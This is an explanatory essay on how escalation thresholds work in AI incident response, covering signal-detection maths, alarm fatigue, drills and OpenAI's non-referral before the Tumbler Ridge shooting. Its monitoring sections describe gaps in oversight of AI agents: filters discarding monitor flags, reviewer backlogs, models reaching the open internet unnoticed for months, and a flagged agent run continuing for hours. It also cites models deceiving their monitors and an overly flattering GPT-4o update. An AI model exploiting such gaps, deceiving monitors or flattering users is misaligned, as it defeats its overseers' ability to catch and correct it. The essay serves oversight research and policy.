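# How well pre-set escalation thresholds work in AI incident response

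## What an escalation threshold is and what counts as working

An escalation threshold is a rule, set in advance, for when a person must pass a warning to someone with more authority or to a body outside the organisation. A hospital may have one for when a nurse must call a doctor, and a software company may have one for when an engineer must wake a colleague at night. Companies that build AI systems also use them, for instance when a chatbot user seems to be planning violence or when a model bypasses its controls.

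A hypothetical company runs a chatbot. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags an account because its owner has written several times about hurting a neighbour. A reviewer reads the conversations the same afternoon, believes the threat, and recommends to her manager that the company call the police. The company's written rule requires a call when the messages show a target, a means and a date. The manager finds a target and a means but no date, so he closes the account without calling the police.

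The classifier's flag is the *trigger*, the observable event that starts an escalation. A *threshold* is a trigger with a level attached. Here, the level is a target, means and date, which together oblige the company to call. The reviewer's recommendation is a *frontline warning*, a concern from the people closest to the evidence, who in other settings are investigators, testers or on-call engineers. The manager judged the account to be a *sub-threshold case*. His decision is also an *override*, because he had the authority to act on the reviewer's warning and chose not to. *Override* also covers the bolder act of accepting that the evidence reaches the threshold and still declining to follow the rule.

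If the evidence did warrant a call, this was a *miss*, a case that someone should have escalated but nobody did. If the manager had called and the police had found a novelist trying out a plot, the call would have been a *false alarm*. If the user had gone to the neighbour's house, found it empty and gone home, it would have been a *near miss*, an event that exposes a dangerous failure but does little or no harm.

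### Four kinds of threshold

People who write about AI incidents use "threshold" for at least four different rules, and readers often mistake a statement about one for a statement about another.

Capability thresholds belong to frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The developer's own evaluation staff apply the thresholds by testing a model, usually before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes two measurements. A "key risk indicator" measures danger, for example by a score on a test of hacking skill, and a "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards hold, for example by the share of harmful requests the model refuses. If the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching one, and if they cannot,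 the developer should pause. This process does not necessarily involve telling anyone outside the company.

Severity levels come from operational incident response, the process engineers use to handle live failures. The engineer on call grades the failure, often on a numbered scale, and the grade determines whom to wake, who takes command and how quickly people must respond. The team can change the grade as it learns more. Most failures graded this way are ordinary outages unrelated to safety.

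A referral threshold concerns a person rather than a model. Staff who review abuse of a service apply it, and when a case meets it, the company reports the user to police on its own initiative. This is called a law enforcement referral. OpenAI had such a threshold in June 2025, when it decided not to refer the ChatGPT user later linked to the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Legal reporting thresholds are the work of legislators and regulators, though the company still makes the first judgement on whether an event qualifies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, requires them to report any "critical safety incident". The definition, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers four events:

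- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, where this causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control over a model, where this causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

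All but the last require that someone has already suffered harm, so most near misses fall outside the law. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its own category of serious incident. Deadlines under the three regimes range from one day to fifteen.

One event can meet some of these thresholds but not others. The man who wrote about his neighbour might qualify for a police referral even though no model has gained a dangerous capability, no system has failed and no critical safety incident has occurred. A model that deceives its monitors during internal use could need to be reported to both the on-call engineer and the State of California, even though no user's conduct needs reporting.

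The confusion can mislead readers about what companies must report. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether they had a written policy of notifying authorities when testing shows that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had none. Google DeepMind pointed to its framework, in which it "aims" to share information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The question was about capability thresholds, and SB 53 requires OpenAI to report critical safety incidents whatever its own policy. But the institute files OpenAI's answer under incident reporting, where a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI need not tell anyone about incidents.

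### Why fix the rule in advance, and why not

The most obvious argument for a rule is speed, since a reviewer who already knows when she must call the police does not have to hold a meeting first. Rules make decisions more consistent, because two reviewers who read the same conversations should reach the same result, whatever shift they work. A rule also helps staff under pressure. In the week before a product launch, everyone involved has a reason to want more evidence of danger before acting, so it is a bad time to decide how much is enough.

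Stelling and colleagues apply the argument about pressure when they score frameworks. They argue that when a company states the risk it will tolerate, outsiders can see if it later lowers its standards, and they give fewer marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". Their own evidence suggests that this protection is limited. xAI put specific capability thresholds into a draft of its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. Whatever xAI's reasons were, a threshold offers little protection against pressure if the company can delete it. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. The argument about pressure therefore holds to the extent that changing the rule would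 have legal or reputational consequences for the company.

One problem with fixed rules is that they miss events nobody foresaw. The people who write a list of triggers can include only what they have imagined, and AI developers do not seem to be looking very hard for other risks. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve frameworks for a commitment to search for kinds of risk not yet on the list, and no company scored above 10%. An engineer who encounters something new will find no instructions in such a document and may reasonably conclude that she doesn't have to do anything.

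A rule can also become a reason not to act. In the invented example, the reviewer believed the threat, which included a target and a means. Because it had no date, the manager could take no further action under the rule, and he can use the missing date to defend that decision if anyone asks. Without a written rule, he would have had to explain why the reviewer was wrong.

The usual reply is to write the threshold as a minimum, so that staff must escalate above it and may escalate below it. This seems reasonable, but it brings back the discretion the rule was meant to limit, along with differences between the day and night shifts. Stelling and colleagues, who mark companies down for discretionary wording, concede that some of it may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. I can't claim that either approach is better in general, but fixed rules look best for events that recur and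 leave little time to respond, and worst for new kinds of events.

### Four measures of effectiveness

Whether a threshold works comes down to four quantities: misses, false alarms, delay, and whether the escalation changed what anyone did.

An invented example illustrates the first two. Suppose the company's reviewers read 1,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 20 of them warrant a call to the police. The reviewers escalate 50 accounts, including 15 of those 20. They miss the other 5, a miss rate of 25%. They also raise 35 false alarms, which is 70% of the accounts they escalated but only about 3.6% of the 980 accounts that did not warrant a call. People call both of those percentages the false-alarm rate, so the same year's work can look careless or excellent depending on which one is used.

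Delay is the time between the evidence reaching the company and the warning reaching someone who can act on it. If delay were measured from when a reviewer opens the file, the week an alert sat unread would not count.

The fourth measure is the share of escalations that led someone to do something they would not otherwise have done. It is easy to leave out, but the other three mean little without it. A company can escalate every dangerous case within an hour, with almost no false alarms, and still gain nothing if the executive who receives the warnings doesn't act on them.

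All of this assumes that someone can tell which cases warranted escalation, but often nobody can. If a user goes on to kill someone, an earlier decision not to escalate looks like a miss, even if the evidence at the time was slight. False alarms are harder to identify. If the police visit a man and nothing happens afterwards, the visit may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a killing, and the record will look the same in both cases.

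Outsiders also hardly ever see the cases. To count misses, they would need the files that reviewers closed without escalating, and those become public mostly through a disaster, a lawsuit or a leak. Companies tend to publish counts of the actions they took. Anthropic, for example, releases the number of accounts it has banned, appeals it has processed and reports it has made of child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute. Those figures do not include the worrying cases its staff considered and left alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, set up an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In February 2026 it announced that members had done so, but did not say which firms took part or what sort of incidents were involved.

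Companies may have a legal motive for not reporting incidents. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that incident reporting could lead to lawsuits. An expert from the Future Society, a non-profit, disagreed, arguing that a company which reports incidents and learns from them builds up evidence that it acted reasonably. Both could be right, because disclosure helps a firm with a good record but probably not one with a string of misses.

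### What developers have disclosed

Because researchers cannot observe outcomes, they have examined what companies say about their procedures. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

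One governance criterion is whether the company has defined escalation procedures for incidents. The table shows each company's score on this criterion, its score on "go/no-go" protocols (the rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model), and its overall score.

| Company | Escalation in incidents | Go/no-go decisions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 75% | 50% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 34% |
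| G42 | 50% | 75% | 24% |
| xAI | 50% | 10% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 75% | 33% |
| Amazon | 25% | 75% | 18% |
| Magic | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Meta | 10% | 75% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 75% | 18% |
| Naver | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% | 8% |

The median score is 25% for escalation and 62.5% for go/no-go decisions, so these companies have written much more about how they will decide to release a model than about what they will do when something goes wrong. Escalation carries less than 2% of the total weight, so the overall score is a poor guide to it. NVIDIA ranks in the lower half overall but first on escalation because it commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. Anthropic scored 50% for promising to develop procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access. xAI described its responses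 in more detail but left itself discretion at each step.

The criterion rewards a detailed description of what the company will do in an incident, including how it will reduce harm and share information. A framework could score well without stating the level of evidence at which a warning must be escalated. Stelling and colleagues also looked only at the frameworks, so a company with good internal procedures and a thin public document scores badly. They say that they measured whether commitments were present and could not judge their quality, and that without independent audits outsiders cannot tell whether a company's practice is strong or its framework is just well written. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

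The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of sources, including companies' other publications and their answers to a questionnaire. In its November 2025 indicator on frameworks for reporting serious incidents, it recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For the Chinese developers, it listed national rules that require providers to report unlawful content and misuse by users, but these duties have little connection to catastrophic risk.

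Two companies gave more detail in the questionnaire. OpenAI wrote that it had formal incident response plans with "escalation thresholds and mechanisms", response leads and on-call rotations, and that it could withdraw a model worldwide at short notice. As evidence, it cited withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. It did not disclose the thresholds. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, claimed to have every element on the institute's list, including a live drill within the past year, round-the-clock contacts with government agencies, and a written emergency plan with a threshold for activating it, a named incident commander and a permanent duty roster. This is the fullest claim any company has made to the institute, but it is among the hardest to check because Z.ai has published no safety framework.

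The 2026 edition, with evidence up to 3 June, covers nine companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the questionnaire, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI gave nearly the same answer as before, again using the flattering model as its example, and Z.ai again claimed everything. The Future of Life Institute still found no commitment by xAI or Mistral to notify governments. Meta had published a new framework under which it would update a model's risk report after a major incident involving that model.

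The larger change was at Anthropic, which had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues did not score it because they considered Anthropic's older policy more comprehensive. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic staff collect reports of "AI Events" through several channels and decide whether each is a serious incident under European rules or a critical safety incident under Californian ones. They notify an incident commander, who can call on a team of specialists, and the company reports to the authorities by the legal deadline. This is a real escalation path with a role at each step, and Anthropic wrote it to comply with the new rules. Its categories for outside reporting also come from those rules, so Anthropic may not report a near miss that the law does not cover to anyone outside the company.

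## Setting how high the threshold stands

A company with a clear escalation path still has to decide how much evidence justifies using it. With a lower threshold, staff miss fewer dangerous cases but escalate more harmless ones. Signal detection theory describes this tradeoff. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century for radar operators and others who had to pick faint signals out of noise.

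Suppose a classifier scores every account on how dangerous its messages look, and the company escalates accounts that score above a threshold. People who later commit violence tend to score higher than people who don't, but the groups overlap because some novelists write alarming things and some killers write very little. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more of the dangerous accounts but also more of the harmless ones. To miss fewer dangerous accounts without raising more false alarms, the company has to tell the two groups apart better, with a better classifier, more context or more skilled reviewers.

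Four quantities describe the result. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases that staff escalate, so a sensitivity of 75% means a miss rate of 25%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases they don't escalate. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are dangerous. The share of escalated cases that are dangerous depends on the other three, and people often estimate it badly.

### An illustration with rare violence

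The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 100,000 flagged accounts, 10 of which belong to people who will commit violence. It can choose between two rules for referring users to the police.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99% |
| Dangerous users referred | 5 | 9 |
| Dangerous users missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless users referred | about 100 | about 1,000 |
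| Share of referrals that are real | 4.8% | 0.9% |

The looser rule has a specificity of 99%, but more than 99 in every 100 of its referrals are false alarms because the base rate of dangerous accounts is so low. The company is looking for 10 dangerous accounts among 99,990 harmless ones, and 1% of the harmless accounts is about 1,000. If 100 of the accounts were dangerous instead of 10, about 8% of the same rule's referrals would be real. A threshold that works on one group of users can therefore do badly on another, and a company that improves the classifier feeding its reviewers may need to reset the reviewers' threshold.

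The number of referrals is weak evidence of which kind of rule a company has. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives no baseline for that total, so it could reflect a looser rule, more users or more violence.

### What each mistake costs

To choose between the rules, the company has to compare the harm from a miss with the harm from a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a given case is real. Let C_miss be the cost of leaving a real case alone and C_false the cost of escalating a harmless one. If the reviewer leaves the case alone, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If she escalates it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Escalating is cheaper when

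(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

and rearranging gives the decision rule:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the reviewer should escalate when the probability of harm exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

Moving from the strict rule to the looser one adds about 904 referrals, of which 4 (0.44%) are real. The extra referrals are justified if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, because the break-even rate is then 0.1%, but not if it is 100 times as bad, because the break-even rate is then 1%. Comparing total harm, measured in units of one false alarm, gives the same answer.

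| | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Strict rule | 600 | 5,100 |
| Looser rule | 1,100 | 2,000 |

The looser rule prevents 4 misses but adds 900 false alarms, so it breaks even if a miss is 225 times as bad as a false alarm. This calculation is useful even though nobody knows exactly how much worse a killing is than an unnecessary police visit, because the company only has to decide whether it is more or less than 225 times as bad.

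A looser escalation rule should be judged by the referrals it adds, because the average over all its referrals can mislead. Suppose a miss is 150 times as bad as a false alarm, so that the reviewer should escalate when the chance of a real incident is above about 0.66%. Under the looser rule, 0.9% of all referrals are real, but that figure includes the more obvious cases, which the strict rule would have caught anyway. Among the referrals that only the looser rule adds, 0.44% are real, which is too few to justify escalating them.

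The formula also assumes that escalating a real case prevents the harm. If the police could stop only one in five of the attacks referred to them, a referral would prevent, on average, a fifth of the harm caused by a miss. A ratio of 1,000 would then count as 200, and the looser rule would no longer be justified. So a company that doesn't know whether its warnings change anything can't work out where to set its threshold, even if it knows its sensitivity and specificity exactly.

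Some people will reject the calculation itself, because with a ratio of 1,000, a company following it would report a man to the police even when there is a 99.8% chance that he is harmless. They could hold that the police should visit a person only if there is substantial evidence against him in particular, however many small intrusions it would take to outweigh a death. This would set a minimum for p that applies whatever the cost ratio. The objection is much weaker when the escalation is a message to a colleague, which is a reason to use a low threshold for internal review and a higher one for calling the police.

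### Who pays for the mistakes

A user who poses no threat suffers much of the harm from a false alarm. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting at which OpenAI's investigators pushed for many more referrals. But the company argued that over-enforcement could do unintended harm, particularly by distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. False alarms also waste police officers' time and take away some of other users' privacy. When a real threat is missed, most of the harm falls on victims and their families.

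The company's losses differ from society's. A false alarm takes up some staff time and perhaps loses it some customers. A miss may lead to a lawsuit and damage its reputation, but only if someone finds out that it had the evidence. A company that bore a tenth of both losses would choose the same threshold as society, because the ratio would be unchanged. Its threshold differs from society's when it escapes more of one loss than of the other. It will refer too few people if misses usually stay secret, but it may refer too many if it has just been sued over a miss and the people it wrongly reports rarely complain. The argument about distressed families could therefore be correct and also serve the interests of the company that makes it.

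The incentives are more lopsided when the warning is about the company's own AI agents, the systems that carry out long tasks such as writing code with little supervision. The company itself bears the burden of nearly every false alarm, in reviewers' hours and interrupted work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the harm from a missed threat may fall on the public. They add that monitors that blocked agents' actions more aggressively would plausibly slow the work down. A company that follows its own interests will therefore tend to set the threshold for these warnings too high.

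### Alarm fatigue

The calculation so far counts the harm from each false alarm separately. But false alarms also affect how people respond to later warnings, and the best measurements of this come from hospitals.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the monitors at 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients, including 381,560 audible ones, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 abnormal-rhythm alarms against the full heart traces, other signals such as blood pressure, and medical records, and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

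Some of these alarms came from triggers that were poorly suited to the patient. A patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, a long-term irregular heartbeat, set off alarms for a condition staff already knew about. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding that alarm only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops. This is better than simply raising the threshold because it would cut false alarms without making staff more likely to miss a new problem.

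The San Francisco team counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) wrote that people in psychology experiments quickly learn to ignore alarms or answer them more slowly when most are false, but that there was little empirical evidence of this effect in hospitals. Bonafide's team later analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses looking after 100 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that almost all of the 11,745 alarms were technically valid, but only 50 were critical. That is 0.43%, about the same as the share of real cases among the looser rule's extra referrals. It also reports that the median response time was 10.4 minutes and that nurses were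 slower at the end of the working day.

However, the nurses reached the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average. So the number of alarms did not stop them from responding to the ones that mattered, presumably because they could often tell which those were. But fifty alarms in one hospital is a small sample, and rare failures can still kill patients. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate*, a study of intensive-care alarms, cites 98 alarm-related incidents reported to a US hospital accreditor between 2009 and 2012, in which 80 patients died.

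If this explanation is right, the damage from false alarms depends partly on what the warning contains. A police officer who receives 1,009 names with no other detail can't do what the nurses did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)* recommends that a request for human attention name the outcome at stake, ask a question the reader can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one, and explain why the system can't decide by itself. The messages have failed if engineers learn to ignore them.

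Staff who can't cope with the alarms may also change the threshold themselves. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes clinicians who turn alarms down until they are inaudible, switch them off or set them to hazardous limits. The project tried new default settings and staff training together in one intensive care unit, but these were not enough, according to the paper's title. The threshold that staff apply may therefore differ from the one in the policy document.

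Evidence from security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for intruders, is less clear. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) studied the problem through analysts' accounts, which can show how analysts regard their alarms but not how many attacks they miss. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study which argued that false positives had no significant effect on the centres it considered.

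### False alarms in the monitoring of AI systems

AI companies now have a similar problem with their own agents. Separate AI models, called monitors, read transcripts of the agents' work and flag anything suspicious. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people read about 50 transcripts. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions reach human review.

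These figures measure how many flags are raised, not how many are false alarms. If even 1% of Anthropic's flags were real and serious, there would be 1,000 such cases a week, twenty times as many as people read. So either nearly all the flags are false or trivial, or the filters are discarding cases that someone ought to see. The published figures are consistent with both explanations.

The number of reviewers can also determine how high the threshold is in practice. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take reviewers about two years to clear at 50 a week. They accept that a company could speed up in an emergency. If it couldn't, a transcript that a person would have read in a quiet week might go unread in a busy one under the same written rule. The delay would be longest during a serious incident, when it would do the most harm.

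Laboratory tests of monitors report false-alarm rates more often, but the samples can be small. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents (2026)* tested a monitor called C-Trace on 50 harmless conversations in each of its case studies and recorded no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 6%, 50 clean results would happen about one time in twenty. At that rate, 100,000 harmless accounts would produce 6,000 false alarms, six times as many as the looser rule in the example. A company would need about 3,000 harmless test cases with no false alarms to be reasonably confident of a specificity of 99.9%.

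*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production (2026)*, a literature review, lists alert fatigue and the lack of a principled way to balance sensitivity against false alarms among the open problems. One partial remedy is to rank alarms instead of suppressing them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing (2026)* uses a program to decide which alarms people should examine first, and leaves the monitor's original decisions in force. A ranking error then delays the review of a case but doesn't dismiss it.

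### Checking a threshold by replaying past cases

A company can test a threshold it has set by applying it to old cases with known outcomes and counting how many it would have escalated. Staff should see only the information available at the time, so that hindsight doesn't affect their judgment. They also need to include harmless cases. After a disaster, it is easy to write a rule that would have caught that one user, so staff need to count how many other people the new rule would have reported.

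Replays are limited by the number of known cases. If a rule catches 9 out of 10 past attackers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The known cases are also likely to be the easier ones, because somebody noticed them. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript its employees had flagged independently. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, argues in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

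A company can also search old records for unknown cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a sweep that selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer examination. The sweep uncovered cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet, including one from January that the company did not find until August. Adding the missed cases from such a search to the collection makes the next replay harder to pass.

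### Sampling the dismissed cases

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reviewing a sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many incidents the threshold misses. This is the most direct check on the threshold, but it works poorly for rare harms.

Suppose a second reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen dismissed cases and finds no misses. If 1% of all dismissals were misses, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The miss rate could therefore still be about 1%, which would mean about 1,000 misses among 100,000 dismissed cases.

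In the earlier example, the strict rule leaves 5 dangerous users among about 99,900 dismissed accounts. A random sample of 300 has only a 1.5% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company would need to review about 45,000 accounts. If the company finds no dangerous users in a sample of 300, it can rule out a threshold that misses a great many of them, but it can't distinguish the strict rule from the looser one.

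The company can improve its chances of finding a missed user by sampling most heavily just below the threshold. If 4 of the 5 missed users are among the 2,000 dismissed accounts with the highest scores, a sample of 300 from that group has about a 48% chance of including at least one of them. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes, the company must then weight the results back to the real mix of cases. Each sampled account represents nearly seven in its group but doesn't represent the other 98,000 dismissed accounts. The company still needs to sample those separately, in case the classifier gave a dangerous user a low score.

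This depends on the second reviewer being right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, security staff reached the correct verdict in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. A reviewer who wrongly overturned 17% of sound dismissals would report about 50 misses in a sample of 300 dismissals that contained none. The company should have someone else check the disagreements before it changes the threshold. The second reviewer should also read the original evidence, since the first reviewer's written reasons may be wrong even when the decision was right.

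### Drills

In a drill, the company plants invented cases among the real ones and tracks what happens to them. It knows how many dangerous cases it has planted, so it can measure sensitivity directly, and it can plant as many as it needs. Pistillo and colleagues cite two precedents. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto officers' X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process real patients' samples alongside samples whose results the regulator already knows.

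AI companies have done this for their monitors but, according to Pistillo and colleagues, have published no comparable test of the people who read the flags. Apollo Research has an interest in the method because it has planted failures in agent transcripts to test monitoring tools at Anthropic and OpenAI. GovAI independently identifies a similar gap. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but a later filter may discard those flags before anyone reads them. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time between attack and detection. If monitors flag 90% of attacks, filters pass on half of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of the attacks they read, a company could accurately report the 90% figure even though only 36% of attacks are escalated.

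Drills can also reveal that a classifier isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological-weapons requests did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so no flags reached a reviewer. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and reported no misuse that had given an attacker usable help. Sampling from the review queue could not have revealed the fault, because the queue contained nothing from those platforms. A test request sent through the same platforms might have exposed it on the first day.

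The drill should continue until someone has dealt with the problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in September 2026, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A drill that ended when the review began would have recorded a delay of only 18 minutes.

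Planted cases have to resemble real ones, which is hard when nobody has seen the attack the company most fears. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so drills probably overstate how well a threshold works on an ordinary day.

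## Judging a case just below the threshold: ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Tumbler Ridge shooting made a sub-threshold case public, because the user killed eight people eight months after OpenAI reviewed her account.

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. The company closed the account but did not contact the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later told Canadian ministers in a letter that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time (O'Leary, 2026).

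Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through another account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return failed to connect the two accounts. O'Leary wrote that the company found the second one only after the killer's name became public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on material from the chat history, describes repeated conversations about firearms between June 2025 and February 2026, and others about explosives, suicide and imagined mass shootings. By September she was asking about a real gun and sharing a photograph of a part she had made for one.

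OpenAI's lawyers describe the same period differently. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), they told a court that her use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The figure of 30 a day covers January to October 2025, so it may include messages from before the ban.

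On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

### Who decided not to call the police

Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from OpenAI, from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, or from people suing the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Journal's original story, and Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' claims and OpenAI's response.

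| | OpenAI's statements | The Journal's sources | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the messages contained | A policy violation, but no credible and imminent planning | Scenarios of gun violence | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
| What staff did | Human reviewers considered a referral | About a dozen staff discussed it, and some urged leaders to contact Canadian police | The investigations team recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) |
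| Who refused | Nobody from public relations; investigators and lawyers apply the standards | Management | The global affairs team, with the approval of chief executive Sam Altman |

The plaintiffs make the claim about the global affairs team "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, took part in the decision. He also denied that political or public relations concerns played a role. In his quoted remarks, he did not say whether any investigator recommended a referral.

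The dispute affects which part of the process needs fixing. If trained reviewers believed the case met the threshold and someone else refused to call the police, a better-worded rule might not have helped. If they were worried but agreed that the case fell short, the rule was at fault. The Journal's account fits either explanation, because staff can urge managers to call the police while accepting that the written criteria don't require it.

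### Imminence, target, means and timing

OpenAI told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter suggests that reviewers also looked for a target, a means and a time, since she wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible for users who do not discuss those details. She did not set out the old criteria, so it is unclear whether a referral required all three or reviewers only took them into account.

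In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly on an ordinary reading of "imminent". Even perfect knowledge of her intentions might not have changed the answer, because she could have decided to kill without yet choosing a day.

A rule that requires several pieces of evidence can miss far more people than any one requirement would alone. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of future attackers mention a target to the chatbot, 70% mention a means and 30% mention a time, and that these are independent. A rule requiring all three would catch about 15% of the attackers, and dropping the time would raise that to 49%. Someone who reveals one element is probably more likely to reveal the others, so the gap would be smaller. Dropping a requirement would also flag more harmless users.

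Evidence that an attack is imminent can also arrive too late to be useful. Mother Jones (2026), in an April investigation of chatbots and mass shootings, describes the chat logs of the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. He had asked when the student union would be busiest, and three minutes before he opened fire he asked ChatGPT a practical question about his gun. A reviewer who waited for clear evidence of imminence would have had three minutes to read the message, reach the police and get them to the campus. By contrast, a boy who stabbed three girls at a school in Finland had made hundreds of queries over nearly four months.

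Evidence about the target can mislead as well. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* relays a claim by Mother Jones that the banned account had discussed attacking a famous, real shopping mall. The magazine did not describe its sources. If the claim is right, the reviewers had a named target, but she attacked a different place. A named target helps police decide which building to guard, but it matters less when they are deciding whether to visit the person who named it. OpenAI's point that she never mentioned the school may help the company argue that it could not have foreseen harm to these particular victims, but it does little to show whether she was dangerous.

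Imminence also changes over time. A case below the threshold in June can be above it by January, so a rule based on imminence requires someone to keep monitoring the case. OpenAI instead closed the account, its only known means of monitoring Van Rootselaar. One threat-assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people often work around an account ban and carry on. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

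The company could have kept the case open and rechecked it periodically, or searched harder for a replacement account. Either would mean monitoring someone it had judged not dangerous enough to report. A company unwilling to do that shouldn't expect a rule that requires an imminent threat to catch people who plan slowly.

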